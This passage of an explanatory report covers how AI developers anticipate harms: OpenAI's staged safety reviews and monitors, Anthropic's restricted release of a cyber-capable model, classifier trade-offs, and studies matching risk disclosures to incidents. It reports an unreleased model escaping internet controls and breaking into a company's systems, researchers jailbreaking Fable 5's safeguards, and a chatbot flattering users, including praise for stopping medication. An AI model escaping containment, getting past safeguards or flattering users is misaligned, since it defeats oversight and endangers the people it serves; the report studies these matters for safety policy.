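- Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

A verdict could settle whether OpenAI is liable for a particular death, but not how often chatbots harm or help people. The trials may still be informative if they make internal records public. Georgetown Law asked, for example, who authorised the April update and what results it needed to pass.

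### What OpenAI's reviews require in late 2026

OpenAI has since changed its reviews a great deal, mostly because of a different kind of incident. In July 2026 an unreleased model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite its safety rules the next month.

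OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

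Before employees use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, it runs further tests and examines the alerts from employees' use of the model. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, adds that weak evidence can halt training or postpone a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

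OpenAI also wants to write a safety case before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power companies use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls this plan an "aspirational north star", and the company was still writing the framework at the time. A safety case that covered the model's manner as well as its dangerous abilities might have helped in 2025, because the team would have had to argue that training the model on users' ratings would not encourage flattery.

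Outsiders see more of this process than they did in 2025. Four research organisations have begun working inside OpenAI to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment among the companies it graded, partly because OpenAI runs a wide range of tests.

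The new stages might not catch another sycophantic update, because they deal mainly with models that escape control or help people carry out attacks. Employees who use a model to write code are unlikely to have the conversations that a distressed teenager has, so the alerts from their use may reveal nothing about flattery. OpenAI (2026) included harmful manipulation in a framework it published in May to meet Californian and European law, but the framework covers only catastrophic and systemic risks, and encouraging one person to give up medication is neither. The sycophancy tests and the rule on qualitative warnings that OpenAI promised in 2025 remain the more direct protection.

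### When withdrawal comes too late

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT on its own machines, took about four days to find the fault and begin removing it. When the fault is silly praise for a bad business idea, withdrawing the update quickly is a reasonable substitute for predicting the problem, because many people notice it at once, complain and lose little. Longer testing would also delay any benefits from the update.

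Withdrawing a faulty update cannot undo anything irreversible that users did in the meantime. Suppose the update led one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to do something irreversible. That would be 500 people in a week, or about 250 if OpenAI withdrew the update after half a week. If OpenAI had first released it to 1% of users, the same fault would have harmed two or three people in that time, and five million others could still have complained about the flattery. A slower rollout limits harms that nobody has foreseen, but everyone else gets the update a few days later.

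Even a slow rollout will miss harms that take months to develop, such as dependence, or that the people affected enjoy. Heavy users of a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to complain. OpenAI withdrew HH because its most vocal users hated it, but the milder flattery of GG caused no similar backlash. To catch such harms, a developer needs to decide in advance what to measure and follow the same users over time. The longer it waits to act, the more people become attached to the model and feel its removal as a loss.

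Withdrawing a model also does not correct what it has already told people. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed users that they had received replies that could encourage anger or impulsive acts. Someone ChatGPT had praised for stopping their medication needed to know that the praise came from a fault. OpenAI could search stored conversations for such replies and write to the people who received them, but it would have to examine some of its users' most private messages.

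## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could help criminals break into computers. It kept the model from the general public and gave it first to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had discovered its mistake with GPT-4o because users complained, but criminals have no reason to complain about a model that helps them, and withdrawing it later does not return stolen data.

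### Why timing decides who gains

Most software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an intruder could use to steal data or disrupt a system. Defenders and attackers search for them in much the same way, so a model that is good at finding them helps both.

Once a flaw is found, defenders have more to do than attackers. An attacker has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working means of attack. Defenders have to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who write a repair, called a patch, that every user has to install.

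Finding a flaw before attackers do protects users only if they also receive the patch before attackers find the flaw. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on 1 March, the maintainers publish a patch on 15 March, and most users have installed it by 15 April. An attacker who finds the same flaw on 20 March can still exploit it on most computers, but by May few are vulnerable. For this reason, researchers usually keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears.

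Writing exploits can also help defenders, because a working exploit proves to maintainers that a flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives this as part of the reason Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

### What Anthropic expected in April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributed the model's skill at finding flaws to its general ability to write and reason about code, so removing that skill would probably have made the model worse at programming.

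Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and feared severe damage to economies, public safety and national security if they reached people who would not use them safely. It hoped defenders could repair the most important software first. But it wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to release similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

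In the earlier payoff example, a company restricted a model to learn what wider use would be like. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to give other people time to make repairs, so the value of the restriction depended on how fast they worked.

### What defenders found

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. A partner bank also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

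Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but the secrecy makes the partners' totals weaker evidence than the results for open-source software.

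Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which by the model's estimate contained 6,202 serious flaws. By 22 May, human reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real and confirmed 62.4% as serious. If the rest were confirmed as serious at the same rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 of them.

Maintainers have judged the findings less severe than the model did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both had rated by early September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers, who knew the software best, gave that rating to 51.3%.

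### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches in its count. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

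Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they are not comparable with the 75 out of 530. In the table, the May total for possible flaws comes from Anthropic's update. The other May figures are those Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source work.

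| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Maintainers produced 532 patches in 164 days, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have. That estimate somewhat overstates the problem, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and some will be false alarms. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard does not measure how many do.

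Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counts far fewer fixes, 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts the fixes marked in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. That list gained 15 fixes between early September and November, while the dashboard total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The list may be out of date, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. Anthropic did not respond when a journalist asked about Garrity's analysis (Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

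By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers get reports sooner this way but have to do more of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still needed a decision.

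Stenberg's results look far worse than the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 94.2% of findings as real. This is partly because curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it has few serious flaws left to find. The 94.2% also covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real flaws that are no use to maintainers because someone had already reported them or the maintainers do not intend to fix them.

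Companies that repair their own code work much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a generally available Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source software was therefore short of people to check and repair flaws, and giving more people a better model for finding flaws would not have solved that. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. The Next Web (2026) reports that the grants would pay for patching, automating scans and repairs, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

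### From 50 partners to three tiers

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also states that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

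A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Approved partners could use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so that work was already well under way on 2 June. But outsiders could not easily tell what had changed over the following week.

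Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity requests. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 999 harmless requests. A stricter classifier that catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5% would block 4,995. It would catch four more harmful requests but block about 4,000 more harmless ones, many of them from people trying to protect their own systems.

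Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after adding a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

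Anthropic tested weaker models, including an open-weight one, and found they could identify the same flaws. By that measure, the marginal risk was small, and the suspension took away nearly three weeks of users' access for little protection. But because Anthropic had not published Fable 5's weights, it could at least withdraw the model and improve the safeguards.

In August Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. SecurityWeek reports that they could have it scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but could not give it their own instructions. A person still had to approve each fix.

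Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that the company introduced for security professionals on 6 October. All three include Anthropic's Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
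| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. Those who want more than Defense Access must also show that they do authorised testing, for example through professional accreditation. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. The existing Glasswing partners moved to the highest tier, and the US government takes part in reviewing applications for that tier.

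The tiers let Anthropic demand more evidence for riskier tasks, which is better than choosing between full access and none. They also let individual researchers and volunteer maintainers apply. But a good independent tester cannot get Red Team Access without an organisation, and a small firm without accreditation must have been registered for at least a year.

### How long the head start lasted

The restriction could give defenders a head start only if Mythos Preview could do things that attackers' tools could not. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached one conclusion about finding flaws and another about exploiting them.

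Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index to measure exploitation. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Several comparisons by people who thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false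 alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

If Epoch is right, withholding the model did more to keep attackers from getting exploits than to keep them from finding flaws. Some evidence suggests that other people were finding the same flaws. Garrity reports that maintainers had patched 18 of the publicly listed flaws before Anthropic told them. Anthropic's list also had about 1,670 duplicates by November, up from two in September, though some of these may be its own repeated findings. Attackers can find and exploit the same flaws that other outsiders find and repair, so leaving thousands unreported is risky even if nobody else has the model.

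Competitors caught up quickly on some tests. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5, from the same month, was the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

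A competitor's model does not end the head start if the competitor also restricts access to it. Attackers gain more when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make a jump that large. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

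By December the best closed models could carry out much harder cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected network whose designers had not deliberately planted any way to break in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

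The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on this network, so the result does not show how the Astra models compare with Anthropic's. But the result came less than eight months after AISI first reported that a model had beaten the small, weakly defended network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

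These estimates put the head start at between four months and a year. Maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws in that time if someone correctly identifies which ones those are, but they cannot repair every flaw on the list at their recent pace.

### Hurried patching and the November outages

The purpose of Project Glasswing is to get software patched, but a patch changes working software and sometimes breaks it. More patches therefore mean more faults, even if programmers are as careful as before. If one patch in 500 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 50 in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage, and one that installs 250 has about a 39% chance. A fivefold increase is plausible, since one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches.

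Organisations can reduce this risk by testing patches for longer, but the flaw stays open while they test. In May Anthropic advised them to shorten both testing and installation. It also recommended measures that do not depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. These are particularly useful here because they give organisations time to test.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations suffered outages, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also grounded flights across the country. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused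 its outage.

The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but did not identify which model found them. This is one official's explanation of one outage. Three of the companies that had outages were Glasswing launch partners, but this is poor evidence that patching caused their outages. The programme chose companies that run a lot of important software, and such companies have outages anyway.

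A review that looks only for misuse would miss this kind of harm, because it can arise even when everyone involved is trying to make systems safer and the model works as intended. Reviewers would have to consider what happens when thousands of organisations act on the model's good advice at the same time.

### Money, choice and exclusion

Critics suspect that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to advertise it. Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that selective access let both companies appear responsible while selling their most powerful models, when they were considering stock market listings. Once the credits ran out, Glasswing partners would pay for Mythos Preview by the amount of text it processed.

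Anthropic clearly benefited from the publicity, but it also gave up two months of sales to customers outside the restricted release, and Epoch's review supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance in exploitation. A commercial motive doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger, but it is a reason to want outside tests, some of which Epoch and AISI have provided.

The objection to letting a private company choose who gets access is stronger. A few executives decided which hospitals, banks and governments would get better protection first, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The company's stated criterion, how many people an attack could affect, is sensible, but outsiders cannot see who was refused or whether competitors were treated the same as customers. The US government's role adds some public accountability for Americans, but less for a foreign electricity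 company that needs the highest tier of access.

If access is limited, someone has to choose who gets it, and choosing at random would be worse than choosing deliberately. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over this work, much like the neutral board that researchers had proposed for staged releases. By October, Anthropic had a detailed application process but still made most of the decisions itself.

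Restricting access also harms the defenders who are left out. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion. A small security firm may lose customers to a competitor that has Mythos, and a town's water company may remain exposed because nobody with access has looked at its software.

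Part of this loss is smaller than it seems, because everyone who installs the patch benefits when a partner repairs a widely used program, and the public models were already good at finding flaws. But neither shared patches nor public models help with software that only one organisation uses and that needs an expert's attention. General release would have helped those organisations, but it would also have helped their attackers. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security bodies expected attackers using AI to overwhelm organisations soon by working faster than defenders could patch.

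### What would show that the restriction worked

Garrity found evidence that attackers used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But as with GPT-2's quiet year, there are other explanations. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or attackers may not have found them yet.

Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, researchers could run a better test. They could use that model on the versions of programs that people have installed and count how many of the flaws on Anthropic's list it can still find and exploit. Defenders will have used their head start well if nearly all the serious flaws are gone, but the restriction will only have postponed the danger if most remain. Anthropic could help by recording how many users have installed each patch, as well as whether a patch exists.

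Researchers could also compare successful attacks over the following year on the about 50 organisations that had access from April and the 150 that joined in June. They would have to match organisations of similar size and importance, because criminals may be more interested in the early partners. They should also count outages, since the harm from failed updates could outweigh the benefit of preventing break-ins.

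Neither comparison would show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview generally in April. GPT-5.5 offers a rough guide, because OpenAI released it that spring and Epoch knew of no resulting catastrophe by June. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploitation than the version of Mythos Preview that partners used, and OpenAI gave the version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders. Its record therefore suggests that a general release with safeguards can be tolerable, which somewhat supports the later release of Fable 5, but it is much weaker evidence about releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards.

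## Adverse-effect reviews compared with recorded incidents

A single case can show that a developer missed a harm, but not how often developers miss harms or which kinds they tend to miss. To find out, researchers have compared thousands of written risk statements with databases of incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. The people who compile these databases rely heavily on news reports.

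### What developers write about their models

Developers who share a model on Hugging Face can attach a model card, a description of the model that can include its risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues analysed all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024.

Most developers wrote nothing about risk. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had a section on subjects such as risks, limitations or misuse, down from 17% in 2022. In nearly 53,000 of these, the developer had not filled in the template. Just 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risk, and many repeated another card word for word. After removing the repeats, Rao and colleagues had 2,863 distinct risks.

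They then sorted all 37,401 mentions of risk, including repeats, into seven categories, and did the same with 869 incidents from the public AI Incident Database.

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
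| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Harm to the economy, society or environment | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about problems they could observe while building and testing a model, such as biased output or texts too long for it to process. These worries were reasonable, since discrimination and system failures made up about half of the recorded incidents.

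The largest shortfall was in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Some developers named a dangerous ability but not the harm it could cause. One card for a video generator listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, without specifying whether the concern was scams, false evidence or fake pornography.

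Academic researchers paid more attention than developers to malicious use, which made up 17% of the risks in a large collection of their work. They paid even less attention than developers to misinformation (6%) and far more to economic, social and environmental harms (18%). They may be right to emphasize these last harms, because they build up slowly and seldom make the news.

The comparison is good evidence that developers as a group write little about deliberate misuse, but a low percentage cannot show that any one of them failed to foresee a particular harm. Developers still mentioned malicious use about 1,500 times, and one who adds five sentences about bias to a model's card lowers the percentage for fraud even if they have not forgotten about it. Rao and colleagues did not check whether the models whose cards they read were involved in the incidents, and many shared models would be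 of little use to a fraudster.

### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues did match individual incidents with the companies involved. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks in regular filings and can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

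The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, along with the filings of 328 companies. They used language models to help sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so afterwards.

For example, two incidents in November 2024 involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, the chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had disclosed that type of risk in both the filing before the incident and the one after it, so the researchers counted the incident as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in either filing, so the researchers counted the incident as missed.

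Half of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power.

The small number of risks that companies named does not fully explain this gap. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year, 29% of the harms to society appeared to have been disclosed in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures but for none of its harms to society.

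When companies had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, they added it to their filings afterwards only 9% of the time. But they have named more kinds of AI risk since the release of ChatGPT, and the share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Harms to society are the exception, with 96% missed since the start of 2024.

This evidence is limited mainly because companies write the filings for investors. Alphabet may have known that a change to its search engine would cost some publishers their readers, but it had little reason to tell investors, because a Turkish news site's losses hardly affect its profits. The absence of a risk from a filing therefore does not prove that the company failed to foresee it. A company's size may also affect what it discloses. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly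 because no single incident was large enough to concern its shareholders.

A disclosure is also weak evidence that a company foresaw a particular harm, because much of what companies write about AI risk is generic. Almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500, the share that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

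The filings are better evidence of which harms companies expect to pay for. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, seek compensation or take their business elsewhere, but hardly anyone can sue over damage to public debate. Fraud follows the same pattern. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a system, for instance to run deepfake ads on Facebook. The victims bear the loss, and the law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

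### Failing to imagine a harm and failing to act on one

To tell whether a developer failed to imagine a harm or failed to act on it, investigators need dated evidence of what the developer knew. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had never considered that its software could design poisons. OpenAI, by contrast, had written that its models should not be sycophantic but did not test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

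Elon Musk's company xAI had received public warnings about its chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photos that other people had posted, and it replied in public with pictures of them in bikinis or underwear. Some pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. In January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

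People had known about this kind of abuse for years. DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, became widely known in 2019. Its makers withdrew it within days because they thought people were too likely to misuse it. In August 2025, after xAI added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator, a coalition of consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate because they were worried about sexual images of people who had not consented.

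Another brainstorming session would have done little for xAI, because others had already identified the harm. The company needed a reason to act, or someone with the authority to delay the feature until better safeguards were in place. A warning alone does not show that a developer was negligent, since developers also hear about many dangers that never materialise. In this case, however, people were already using other tools to make such images, and a narrow safeguard was possible.

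Blocking sexualised edits of real people would have kept nearly all the benefits of image editing, from restoring family photos to designing advertisements. It would also have blocked a few legitimate uses, such as a swimwear shop showing customers how a bikini would look on them, but that loss is small compared with the harm to people whose photos were sexualised.

X is a private company, so Allmendinger and colleagues could not include it. They report that several listed companies acted on known harms only under outside pressure. For example, Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook in late 2021, after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle a privacy case in Illinois.

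Developers now face legal risk in the European Union for the kind of harm that Grok caused. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the AI Act allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €700 million.

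A ban works best against a harm that people can already describe. This ban took effect more than seven years after DeepNude and eleven months after the Grok images. It is too recent for anyone to know how much abuse it will prevent.

### Tools that suggest uses and harms

Software may help developers identify harms they have not thought of. Some tools use a language model to generate possibilities. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4 propose uses for a technology in 46 areas of life, from education to farming, and specify who would run the system and whom it would affect in each case.

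GPT-4 listed 138 uses of face recognition and analysis, and developers reported that more than half of them rarely came up at work. The list included beneficial uses, such as noticing distress in elderly people who need care. It left out three of the 75 uses the researchers had found in published papers. One was smart glasses that display the name and social media activity of people the wearer meets.

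Developers who learn of a use may still underestimate its risk. ExploreGen classified more than half of the 138 uses as high-risk or prohibited under the EU's AI Act, but the developers considered most of them only slightly to moderately risky for society. Compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of the classifications, though they had seen ExploreGen's answers before giving their own.

Other tools search for past failures, as Kristian Hammond advised developers to do. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes one that compares a planned product with 2,034 incidents. It looks for similar wording and for shared features, such as the type of technology and the field of use. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it found an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A search based on wording alone returned a dispute over an image generator's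 training data.

GPT-4o rated the tool's suggestions above those from the wording search in 86% of comparisons. The researchers had also used GPT-4o's ratings to train the tool, so this result partly measures GPT-4o's consistency with its own ratings. However, a researcher who judged 50 of the comparisons agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

Searching past incidents works only when something similar has already gone wrong and somebody has reported it. xAI would have found plenty of examples, but the drug designers might have found none.

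Farsight, a tool by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), combines both methods. As someone writes instructions for an AI application, it displays news about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, people affected and possible harms. The researchers also tested whether people became better at foreseeing harms on their own. They divided 42 participants into three groups, which used Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide. Before and after using these, participants listed without help the harms that a program for summarising text might cause.

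People listed an average of 2.4 more harms after using Farsight than before, and 3.0 more after using the simpler version. The written guide made almost no difference. Participants who had used the software also thought more about how people would use a product and less about its technical faults. This is useful because developers' model cards concentrate on those faults.

People named more harms after using the software, but on average raters judged those harms to be no more likely or severe than the ones named before. The raters barely agreed with one another, although all had experience in responsible AI. This suggests that even experienced people will disagree about which harms on a longer list deserve a team's time.

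Most teams discuss risks together, and AI may help them too. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, half of them with an AI assistant. The table shows how many ideas teams produced for two products, a chatbot companion and a system for allocating donated kidneys.

| Product | Ideas | With AI | Without AI |
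|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | Risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot companion | Benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Kidney allocation | Risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney allocation | Benefits | 33 | 27 |

For the chatbot, the assistant helped teams list more than twice as many benefits but only a fifth more risks. Raters found the assisted teams' ideas more plausible but no more original. The quality of ideas about the kidney system improved little, perhaps because participants lacked the medical knowledge to build on the assistant's suggestions.

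The risks people identified themselves were more often about society and the long term, while those the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or could not do. A team that relies on the AI's suggestions may therefore get more of what developers already write about. Participants preferred to develop their own ideas first and ask for help when they got stuck. One said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

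Teams with the assistant also felt less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it to a friend, although the product was the same. They may have felt reassured because they had found better ways to reduce the risks. But a long, tidy list might also make a team overconfident.

Nobody has shown that any of these tools reduces harm. Wang and colleagues counted and rated ideas, and Govers and colleagues measured participants' feelings and the quality of ideas. Tang and colleagues asked 21 people to rate their own risk assessments before and after using RiskLens. The ratings rose on all 11 measures, but the study had no comparison group. Herdel and colleagues asked practitioners what they thought of the generated uses. None of the researchers followed a product after its release.

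A direct test would have to be large because incidents are rare. If 2% of new AI products caused a recorded incident within a year and a tool halved that rate, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 products made with the tool and the same number made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a smaller study, researchers could check whether teams that use a tool change or drop more features than other teams, and ask independent specialists whether the changes were sensible.

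The nearest evidence is research, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But those operators reported real safety problems, which are harder to dismiss than hypothetical harms generated by a team or its software.

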